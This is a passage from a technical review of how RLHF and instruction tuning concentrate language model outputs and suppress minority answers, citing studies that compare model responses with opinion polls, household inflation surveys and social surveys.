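The distance from the reward model fell by 29% and 41%, so the new objective changed the model in the intended direction on this measure. Yet entropy, the study's own measure of diversity, also fell, and the responses became more than twice as long. The distance is calculated from the probabilities of individual texts, which depend heavily on length. It also doesn't compare the model with people, and the experiment provides no evidence that views held by a minority of raters became more common in the model's answers.

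### Why a different KL penalty is not enough

A forward KL penalty does not necessarily preserve the minority, even though reverse KL is the one known as mode-seeking. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In imitation, the human distribution is the target, and the divergence only determines how an imperfect learner falls short of it, whereas in RLHF the penalty helps define the target. With β = 0.1 and an 80/20 split, the target already favors the majority by a million to one, so a model that matches it exactly will almost never give the minority response.

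GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty gives a different target, β × Ref(x) / (Λ − r(x)), where Λ is larger than every reward and chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. They also prove that training with this penalty is not equivalent to minimizing a forward KL toward any fixed target, so findings about forward KL from imitation do not carry over.

For the 80/20 split with equal reference probabilities, the two formulas leave the minority's answer with these shares:

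| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁵⁸ % | 0.4% |

At the usual settings, both penalties leave the minority answer far below 20%. But many users would still see an answer that appears 3.5% of the time, or once in 29 answers, whereas 0.0001% is only one in a million. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more than the type of KL, but in this example the type also matters a great deal. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also disagree with them about how much the type matters in practice. In experiments on mathematics and database queries, they found that a suitable divergence from the initial model improved the chance of solving a problem in both one attempt and several.

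Under either penalty, two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is. If the reference model gives one of them nine times as often as the other, so does the trained model. Rewards are usually tied like this in reinforcement learning on problems with a checker, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. A rare correct answer may become more likely as the wrong ones disappear, but the common correct answer gains in the same proportion.

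In actual training, the rare answer can do worse than that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary reverse KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended with a single answer, even though the optimum would have kept both. That answer was usually 1, which the model had favored from the start.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* offers a likely reason. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, a model that always gives the same correct answer gets as much reward as one that gives all of them, and a weak penalty adds only a slight preference for keeping them. Suppose 70% of the original model's correct answers were "1" and 30% were "2". Dropping "2" altogether then lowers the score by β × −ln 0.7, where β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 0.001, that is less than 0.0004, compared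 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Random fluctuations in training can easily outweigh such a small difference.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely after training. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one answer had a reward of 1 but was about seven times rarer in the reference model than another with a reward of 0.75. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at a β of 0.132, and the more likely answer did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

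Their fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses this balance point. Among the responses whose reward is above a threshold, it picks the one most probable under the reference model as the anchor. Every other response above the threshold then gets the anchor's reward plus β × ln( Ref(anchor) / Ref(response) ). If the anchor is nine times as common as another good response and β is 0.1, the bonus is 0.22. This multiplies the rarer response's probability relative to the anchor by nine, so the two end up equally probable.

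With MARA, many runs on the 1-or-2 task produced both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on requests from real users and counted how many distinct kinds of response it gave. Two standard methods scored 3.96 and 3.88, and two versions of MARA scored 4.14 and 4.62, each with a margin of error of about 0.25. The average reward from a second reward model, not used in training, also rose. But MARA scored no better than the standard methods on a measure of how much the responses differed in meaning, and lower than the model before training.

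MARA aims to give every response above a reward threshold the same probability, regardless of how many people favor it. If both answers in the 80/20 case are above the threshold, the target is 50/50. If only A is, MARA doesn't boost B. Minority answers are the most likely to fall below the threshold, because an answer that most raters vote against has a lower reward. MARA also treats each text as a separate response, so a view that can be worded in more ways would still get more of the total probability.

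### One reward for raters who disagree

All of these repairs start from a single score for each answer, and computing that score discards some information about the raters. If 80 of 100 raters always prefer A and the other 20 always prefer B, the gap between the two scores is 1.39. The gap is the same if all 100 raters are unsure and each picks A 80% of the time. Only the first group contains a minority with a stable opinion, but the two groups can't be told apart from the scores.

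When there are more than two possible answers, a single score can also misrepresent which ones people want. Slocum and colleagues report that Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) analyzed reward learning as a case of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many other candidates voters rank below it. An answer can score well under this rule without being anyone's favorite.

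Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order X, M, Y and the other 40% rank them Y, M, X. M is a vague compromise that nobody puts first. If raters compare every pair equally often, X wins 60% of its comparisons, M wins 50% and Y wins 40%. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put X about 0.27 above M and M about 0.27 above Y. With an even-handed reference model, training would lead to these shares:

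| Answer | Raters who rank it first | Model at β = 1 | Model at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 43% | 93% |
| M | 0% | 33% | 6% |
| Y | 40% | 25% | 0.4% |

At β = 0.1, the compromise appears 15 times as often as the answer that 40% of raters want most. At β = 1, with no sharpening, the model still gives M a third of the time. Preference matching would produce the same β = 1 column, because it reproduces the shares implied by the scores, which do not fit these raters. Slocum and colleagues' proof for several answers assumes that raters' preferences follow the formula, which excludes such cases.

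According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that no single reward function can represent diverse preferences. They support this with a lower bound on the mismatch. Xiao and colleagues themselves argue that even a perfect reward model would not be enough, because the KL penalty then distorts the preferences it represents. The example with X, M and Y has both problems, and fixing one does not fix the other.

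### When the minority is noise

Slocum and colleagues themselves give a reason not to remove the sharpening completely. HH-RLHF, on which they trained, is the dataset with the 37% disagreement rate, much of which may be random error. They suggest this noise as one reason why their models got worse at high values of α. (Xiao and colleagues also cite a rate of 37%, but seem to take it from a different study.)

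If raters split about 75 to 25 on every comparison in such a dataset, two randomly chosen raters would disagree about 37% of the time. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the trained model would give the less popular response about once in 77,000 answers. That is a good result if the 25% are rating mistakes, but if they are people who would give the same answer again next week, the model has stopped representing a quarter of the raters.

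Random error is a reason for some sharpening, but it is hard to justify a tenth power on that ground alone, since squaring the raters' ratio would already reduce the 25% to about 10%. The more serious problem is that β is the same for every prompt, so the setting that suppresses arithmetic slips also suppresses minority views on income inequality. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and where the response depends on opinion or preference. However, their training objective does not distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and they can't be distinguished from a reward gap of 1.39 either.

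## Do language models give minority answers as often as survey respondents do?

In theory, RLHF at its usual settings turns an 80% majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. Researchers can test this by asking a model questions from opinion polls and comparing how often it gives each answer with the share of the public that did.

A model's answers can differ from the public's without suppressing the minority answer. If 55% of people say yes to a question and 45% say no, a model that says yes 45% of the time has the wrong majority but still gives both answers often. A model that says yes 99% of the time matches the majority but says no far less often than people do.

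A model can also match the national total while omitting minority opinions within each group. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 70% of one party and 30% of the other answer yes to a question, so the country is evenly split. If a model always gives yes when prompted to answer as members of the first party and no for the second, its total is still an even split, but it omits the views of the 30% in each party who disagree with their party's majority.

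Language models' answers vary too little, and make groups look more uniform than they are, because the models concentrate on the most common answer. When a model's most common answer differs from the public's, there are other causes, such as training text or raters that don't represent the public, and a developer would have to fix the problem with different data.

### Reading a response distribution from one token

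In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned 15 Pew Research Center polls into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. They used the individual replies to calculate how the US public answered each question, and how each of 60 groups did, defined by traits such as party, age, income and religion. They then tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and five had been tuned further on human examples or feedback.

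The researchers read the model's next-token probabilities for the letters that stand for the options (A, B, C and D), left out the option of refusing to answer, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. These percentages show how often the model would choose each option at a temperature of 1, so the researchers did not have to ask each question thousands of times.

To compare these shares with the public's, they needed a measure that takes the order of the options into account. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the truth than one that always answers "not at all". KL divergence would treat the two models as equally wrong. The 1-Wasserstein distance numbers the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers costs that share times the number of steps it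 moves. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the match score for a question is

Score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares an invented public with three invented models.

| Answer | Public | Model that always gives the most common answer | Model with the shares reversed | Model that gives every answer equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
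| A great deal | 40% | 100% | 10% | 25% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 20% | 0% | 30% | 25% |
| Not at all | 10% | 0% | 40% | 25% |
| Distance | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Matching the public's answers to those of the model that always says "a great deal" means moving 30% of them one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The total distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The model with reversed shares gets the same score, although it has the wrong majority and still gives every answer, so a low score doesn't show that a model has suppressed any answers. A high score is also weak evidence that a model knows public opinion, since a model that picks options at random gets 0.83 here.

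### What the 2023 models did

Each of the 60 groups matched the US public better than any of the nine models did. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback generally did worse than its base models. The base model davinci scored 0.77 to 0.79 for agreement with five groups ranging from very conservative to very liberal, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 to 0.72. Ada, a small early base model, scored highest, at 0.79 to 0.82. Random answers also do well on this measure, so ada may have scored well because it spread its probability widely.

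Text-davinci-003 matched liberals best of the five groups, with a score of 0.72, but davinci matched them more closely, at 0.77. If tuning had only moved the model's opinions toward those of liberals, that score should have risen.

Text-davinci-003 probably scored lower because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested whether it was giving some group's most common answer and leaving out the rest. They took the actual distribution of each political group's answers on contentious topics and sharpened it with a temperature, so that nearly all the weight fell on the group's most common answer. Text-davinci-003's answers were close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. None of the other models showed this pattern.

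Text-davinci-003's answers thus leaned toward one side of the public and left out the disagreement within that side. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a researcher who looked only at the most common answers would have judged the model highly representative of Democrats.

The result matches what the mathematics of RLHF predicts, but it does not show that RLHF was the cause. The nine models differed in size and training data as well as in tuning, and the companies had published incomplete descriptions of how they made the models.

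All the models matched certain groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. According to OpenAI, almost none of the workers who rated responses for a related model were over 65. Unrepresentative raters can't be the whole explanation, though, because the base models, whose responses nobody had rated, also matched these groups poorly.

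Telling a model which group to represent helped only a little. For 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, the researchers described the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they counted only the description that worked best, which favors the models. Every model except ada improved somewhat, but in most cases all the groups gained about equally, so the groups whose opinions the models had matched poorly stayed behind.

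These models are long out of date. A year later, *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (2024) again found a model's answers to be more deterministic than people's, but GPT's average attitudes were inconsistent and favored no particular ideology. A model's answers can therefore vary too little without the liberal tilt seen in text-davinci-003.

### Where people agree and where they split

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison. They combined 20 datasets of human responses, including opinion polls, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. They tested how well 45 models, both base and tuned, could reproduce the share of participants who gave each answer.

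Their score uses the total variation distance, which is the fraction of a model's answers that would have to change for its shares to equal the human ones. They compare this with the distance for a guesser that gives every option the same probability:

Score = 100 × ( 1 − model's distance / equal guesser's distance )

A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than the equal guesser scores 0. In the income survey, where the human shares are 55, 20, 15 and 10%, the equal guesser's distance is 0.30. A model that gives A 99% of the time is at a distance of 0.44, so it scores −47, even though it has the right majority. (For the published scores, Hu and colleagues divide by the equal guesser's average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down on questions where people are evenly split.)

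Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. They grouped the questions by how divided people were, using an entropy scale that runs from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where the options are equally popular. On questions with broad agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain was steadily smaller on questions that divided people more, with a correlation of −0.94 across the groups. It disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the tuned models did worse than the base models.

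For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The income survey has an entropy of 0.84, just inside the range where tuning does harm.

On questions with broad agreement, a tuned model can match survey respondents better overall than a base model does and still give the minority answer too rarely. Suppose 90% of people say yes and 10% say no. A tuned model that answers yes 99% of the time scores 77.5 under the formula, while a base model that answers yes 70% of the time scores 50. Yet the tuned model says no only a tenth as often as people do.

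Hu and colleagues read the shares for base models from token probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, but asked tuned models to state the percentages in words, because this matched the public's answers much better than the tuned models' token probabilities did. The SimBench scores for tuned models therefore measure how well they can estimate the public's answers. A model that can give 20% as the share of people who choose B may still hardly ever answer B itself. The comparison between base and tuned models also mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of asking differently.

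Hu and colleagues tried to separate the loss of spread from the other effects of tuning. In their statistical analysis, tuning lowered the score by 1.74 points by reducing the entropy of the models' answers, but raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, which they think reflect better instruction-following. The net effect was therefore positive on average, at least when the task was to estimate shares.

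Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the mode-seeking KL divergence in RLHF, but their data fit equally well with GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation that the target distribution is already concentrated. Tuned models have usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so comparing models only before and after the whole process can't show which stage reduced the spread.

Some of the low scores have little to do with how much people disagree. The five best models all scored below zero on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others for one's own benefit. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models reluctant to adopt views that violate social norms. If so, the models' most common answer on such items may differ from people's, but we can't tell from the score alone whether this is the problem or whether the models' answers vary too little.

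### The right average without the population

The lack of spread in models' answers is clearer in comparisons with household surveys on inflation, because there the models get the average right. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks Americans how much they expect prices to change over the coming year. Dalloul and Pfeifer's *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?* compares this survey and two similar ones with the answers of five models: two versions of Llama-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. One of the two researchers summarizes the paper in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026).

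In 2020 the median household expected inflation of about 3%, and so did the median simulated household. But households' answers ranged from about −25% to +27%, while 95% of Llama-3's fell within a range of two percentage points. Across the three surveys, between 44% and 70% of people gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one, while practically none of the models' answers were that far from it.

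The researchers gave the models varied personas based on census data. They also told the models to disregard anything after a certain date and not to look up statistics. None of this widened the range of answers.

Dalloul and Pfeifer think the models are repeating numbers memorized in training, from official inflation tables and news reports about the surveys. Memorization would be a different cause of concentrated answers from human preferences. To test this idea, they trained a small Llama-3 model to forget the official inflation figures and the published survey averages. They used gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on those numbers, and negative preference optimization, which treats them as undesirable answers.

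| Respondents | Gave exactly the most common answer | More than 3 points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 before unlearning | 92% | 0% |
| Llama-3 after gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| Llama-3 after negative preference optimization | 37% | 43% |
| People in the survey | | 44% |

Both methods restored the spread of answers, but this doesn't prove that memorized figures had caused the problem. The model was also training on individual survey replies while it was forgetting the averages, so it could have learned the human range from those replies.

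After gradient ascent, the model also assigned some of the recovered spread in answers to the wrong groups. It predicted the highest inflation expectations for people with a college education and high incomes, the opposite of the human pattern. A researcher who looked only at the overall distribution would have missed this.

The personas may have failed because most disagreement about future inflation is between people with the same demographic traits. Goldfayn Frank (2026), in comments on similar work at the European Central Bank, notes that traits such as age, gender, education and income explain a very small share of the variation in people's inflation expectations. A model that always gave the correct average for each combination of age, income and education would still leave out most of that variation.

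An unpublished paper by Rillo, an economist at Yale, helps show that the missing variation is more than noise. In the New York Fed's survey, most of the variation comes from persistent differences between people, so someone who expects unusually high inflation one month tends to expect it in later months. The models' simulated answers varied mainly over time, as if a single average person were following the news. Rillo also finds that the link between personal traits and expectations is about a tenth as strong in the models' answers as in people's.

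Rillo describes that link among people as large. Rillo and Goldfayn Frank can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because the averages of two income groups may reliably differ by a percentage point or two while people within the same group differ by twenty points.

Some of the minority answers that models omit are bad forecasts. A household that expected 27% inflation in 2020 was wrong, and a model meant to inform people about inflation should not give that answer as often as households did. But an economist simulating households needs those answers, because people save and spend according to their beliefs, even mistaken ones. A simulation that leaves out the mistaken households will predict household behavior badly.

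Some of the evidence on inflation is positive. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 the information and personal characteristics of respondents to a Bank of England survey. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation, so it could not have memorized the later figures. An earlier version of the paper (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) reports that the model's overall distributions matched the survey's quite well after the researchers tuned the temperature. This fits the idea that memorized numbers narrow the answers. However, choosing a temperature to get a good match takes the amount of spread from the survey, so the match is weaker evidence of how varied the model's answers would be at its ordinary setting.

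*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* takes a more favorable view of the field as a whole, citing studies of public opinion, voting and moral judgment in which answers sampled from models approximated human distributions surprisingly well. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a good approximation, since Dalloul and Pfeifer's models would look excellent to anyone who compared medians.

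The loss of spread was milder in Peng, Aassve and Cavalli's *AI as Respondent*, a study of family ideals in China and the United States. The study used a factorial survey, in which people rate short descriptions of invented families whose features vary. About 5,200 people in China and 5,900 in the United States had rated these descriptions. The researchers gave the same descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, and DeepSeek in English and Chinese, with personas copied from real respondents.

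The models' ratings mostly matched people's on what makes a family better, such as good communication, the respect of the community and a higher income. The variance of the models' ratings was between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. Depending on the model, that is from less than half to over 80% of the human variance. The models also rated harmony and respect higher than people did, which is an error in the average, separate from the loss of spread. They did not reproduce the differences between men's and women's answers.

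Peng, Aassve and Cavalli call this last result a flattening of subgroup differences, which is different from a loss of variety within a group. If a model gives men and women the same wide range of answers, it loses the difference between them but keeps the variety within each group. A model can also exaggerate the difference while losing the variety, for example by giving all women one answer and all men another.

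### People who don't fit the type

A model could match the public on every question in a survey and still leave people out, because minorities also consist of people with unusual combinations of views. Suppose a survey asks about gun control and abortion, and each question splits the public evenly between a liberal and a conservative answer:

| Answers to the two questions | Public | Model |
|---|---|---|
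| Liberal on both | 35% | 48% |
| Conservative on both | 35% | 48% |
| Liberal on one, conservative on the other | 30% | 4% |

Half of the model's answers to each question are liberal, the same share as among the public. But people with mixed views make up 30% of the public and only 4% of the model's simulated respondents. The correlation between the two answers is 0.4 for the public and 0.92 for the model.

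Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, looked for this pattern in 28 models. They gave the models demographic personas, asked them 52 attitude questions, and compared the answers with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. For each model, they calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of questions, and then the share of the total variation that falls along a single line, such as one from left to right. In the two-question example, that share is 70% for the public and 96% for the model.

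In these results, the models' opinions were substantially more correlated with one another than people's were. The main division was too prominent, and the models lacked weaker patterns that cut across it in the human data.

Barrie and Cerina also recalculated the correlations with the personas' traits held constant, which weakened them far more among the models' answers than among people's. Much of the consistency in a simulated person's opinions therefore came from the demographic description. Two real people with the same description may still be a consistent liberal and a consistent conservative, and the models reproduced less of that difference. This suggests that the models flatten differences within groups, although a correlation doesn't show how often a group's minority answer appears.

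Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, found a similar simplification in whole lives. Their benchmark, SSDataBench, compares simulated people with real ones from seven surveys, including the General Social Survey, the British survey Understanding Society and the China Family Panel Studies. It covers marriage, health, income and abilities as well as attitudes. Xie and colleagues tested 15 models on five kinds of pattern:

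- how common each value of one variable is
- how two variables are related
- how well several variables together predict an outcome
- in what order events such as marriage occur in people's lives
- how that order depends on a person's background

When the prompt gave only a few details about each person, the models tended strongly to reduce the variety of real people to a few simplified types. For instance, a model might give nearly every simulated graduate the same sequence of degree, job, marriage and children. Each life would be plausible, but graduates who had children first or never married would be too rare. Training on data from the field improved the results in a preliminary test.

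SimBench gives indirect evidence that models flatten the differences within groups. For the five best models, scores were between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when the models had to estimate the answers of a particular group instead of the general population. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for political groups and only 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues picked the questions on which groups differ most, so the drops would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. A lower score could also mean that the model is wrong about what most religious people think, rather than that it flattens their differences. The plainest evidence of flattening is still the older result for text-davinci-003, which gave the liberal majority's answers but not those of liberals who disagree. Hu and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025) for the finding that models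 make the members of a group look more alike than they are.

When language models simulate survey respondents outside the United States, they can treat everyone in a country as one type of person. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the European Social Survey. If it is right, a model simulating a Swede gives the answer it associates with Sweden, whatever else the description says about her.

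SimBench's scores also vary widely by region. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on the Pew questions from OpinionQA, 48 on a survey of African countries, 45 on the European Social Survey and 20 on a survey of Latin America. The questions differ between surveys, so the differences in score may not be due to the countries. For Asia, the most specific result here is the Chinese half of the family study. It concerns ideals of family life, so it is weak evidence about political opinion in China and even weaker evidence about Asia as a whole.

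### Would newer models do better?

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The best models in SimBench and the inflation study, and all the models in the family study, date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

SimBench gives some reason to expect progress. Larger models generally scored higher within each family, and among eight models the score had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. More thinking time made no real difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without a reasoning step and 39.5 with one. But the tuned models were stating percentages, so the trend suggests that better models will know more about how opinions are divided. It doesn't show that they will give the minority's answer more often when asked the question themselves.

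*HouseholdBench* (2026) measures how well models, including Anthropic's much newer Fable 5.1, predict the finances and beliefs of households in survey data. Fable 5.1 came close to XGBoost, a standard statistical method for tables of data, but no model beat XGBoost overall. Small open models did better than the leading ones on the numerical tasks after the researchers fine-tuned them and combined 16 predictions into one.

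Predictions of this kind can be good even when they vary far less than the real answers. If a model can't distinguish between two similar households, one expecting 1% inflation and the other 9%, predicting 5% for both limits the largest possible error to four points. Combining 16 predictions works for the same reason, because it evens out the differences between them. A survey simulated from such predictions would show both households expecting 5%, and the 1% and 9% answers would be missing.

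## Does a model lack the minority answer, or only fail to give it?

In SimBench, the percentages that tuned models wrote out matched the public much better than their token probabilities did. A model that answers A 99% of the time may therefore still hold the information that 20% of people favor B. A developer needs new data to restore minority answers if training has erased them, but a different way of asking may be enough if the information survives.

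### Three ways to read a model's answers

A researcher can read the model's next-token probabilities for the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did. She can also ask the same question many times in separate conversations and count the answers. Or she can ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. For one-letter answers at a temperature of 1, the first two methods should agree. The third gives a stated distribution, which the model generates as text, and nothing in the software makes those percentages match how often the model gives each answer.

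*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares next-token probabilities and stated distributions with a mixed method, in which the model writes 30 simulated answers in a single reply. The questions came from OpinionQA, from an international set of opinion questions, and from a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of one country. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers, where zero is a perfect match.

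| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Giving every option the same probability, which requires no information about the group, would score 0.36. The next-token probabilities scored worse than that, but every model's stated percentages scored better.

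The distribution a model states can differ from its answers in which option is most likely, not only in how spread out it is. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three openly available models to predict the answers of people in 66 countries and regions to the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest next-token probability. For example, a model might state that most people in a country favor B but answer A when told to respond as one of them.

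Stated percentages and next-token probabilities were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer, or one close to it on the scale. Stated percentages scored better overall because their spread across the answers was closer to that of people. On three other sets of questions, people's answers had an average entropy of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean a more even spread. Six models' next-token probabilities averaged only 0.32, while the stated percentages averaged 0.85, which is more even than people's answers.

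Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions, weighted so that the mixture usually keeps the model's actual top answer. The mixture kept that answer on 96% of questions, compared with 72% for the stated percentages alone, but it was further from the human answers (a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.29). The mixture may describe a model more fairly in an evaluation, but it does not change the answer a user gets.

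### Describing a distribution without being able to draw from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 trials at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected only which option the model always gave.

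Results were little better when the instruction was to choose among the numbers 1 to 5 with equal probability: a single number made up 94.3% of the answers. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the researchers ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

They then tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, such as describing the bias, giving worked examples and giving step-by-step instructions for drawing at random. The average distance from the requested shares never fell below 0.43. When the model instead wrote 20 answers in one reply, or stated the percentages, the distance was 0.03. A list with one item was as far off as a single answer. The 20 answers were not independent draws, since they came in nearly the same order in every reply, and simulated coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails.

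In these tests the prompt already contained the percentages, so a model could state them correctly without any information about people. The comparison with real opinions is stronger evidence. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from OpinionQA and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas. The distance between the pooled answers and the public's was 0.46. When they instead asked for the public's percentages in a single request, without personas, the distance was 0.22.

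The researchers also ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the answer never changed. A real person would often repeat her answer too, but each persona had only six traits, such as age, race and party, and people who share all six still disagree. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help.

GPT-4o's stated percentages were more accurate than the personas' separate answers even where the model seemed to have poor information about public opinion. On the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, their distance from the public's answers was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas' answers.

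### The part that tuning plays

To find out where the failure comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on five sets of requested shares:

| Model | Distance before tuning | Distance after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were also unreliable, each failing on two of the five sets, but tuning made every model worse on average. OLMo-2's developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training, and the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training alone does not have this effect, since a version of Qwen2.5 given extensive further pre-training, mostly on code, did slightly better than the original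 base model.

The base models had received worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models had not, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers removed this doubt with a further experiment, in which they kept the prompt fixed and added varying amounts of the change that tuning had made to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For Qwen2.5, the distance grew from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 1.25 times the change.

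These results are good evidence that tuning causes much of the failure, at least in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They don't show that RLHF in particular is the cause, because Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, and in OLMo-2 the distance had already grown before preference training began. Each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before, so we can't tell from the figures what any stage would have done alone.

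### Why a higher temperature is not enough

The logits, the scores that the software converts into probabilities, show how large the problem is. The gap between two options' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and a temperature of T divides that gap by T. When GPT-4o was asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, its gap was 14.75 nats, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. The correct gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85 nats, so reaching it would take a temperature of 14.75/0.85, or about 17.

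OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which A would still be about 1,600 times as likely as B. A temperature of 17 would be unusable because it would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens nearly as likely as A, unless the software restricted the choice to the listed options. Two of the four sets of shares that Jang and colleagues examined this way had gaps above 14 nats. The other two had gaps of 3.75 and 9.21 nats. The 9.21 gap was between two options that should have been equally likely, which no temperature can achieve because dividing a gap never brings it to zero.

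Results on real opinion questions are less uniform. On 13 such questions, raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the distance between its answers and the public's only from 0.48 to 0.46. But Meister and colleagues found that flattening GPT-4's next-token probabilities cut its distance from 0.55 to 0.27, while doing the same to Llama 3 70B barely helped. Some models' probabilities therefore contain useful information about the less common answers, even when the model hardly ever gives them.

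Newer models differ greatly in how concentrated their choices are. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, whereas GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total. When five options should have been equally common, GPT-5.4 still gave one of them 46% of the time. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range among seven models that had to choose at random between equivalent options. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, scores for written tasks in English ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold with it on.

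### When raters prefer familiar text

One explanation for the narrowing is the raters' taste. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have found in other settings. They call this typicality bias. If raters reward familiar text, preference training will favor the most common response even among equally good ones.

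They use the probability of a text under the reference model as a measure of how familiar it is. The reward then has two parts, the true quality of the response and a bonus for familiarity, with α setting the size of the bonus:

r(x) = quality(x) + α × ln Ref(x)

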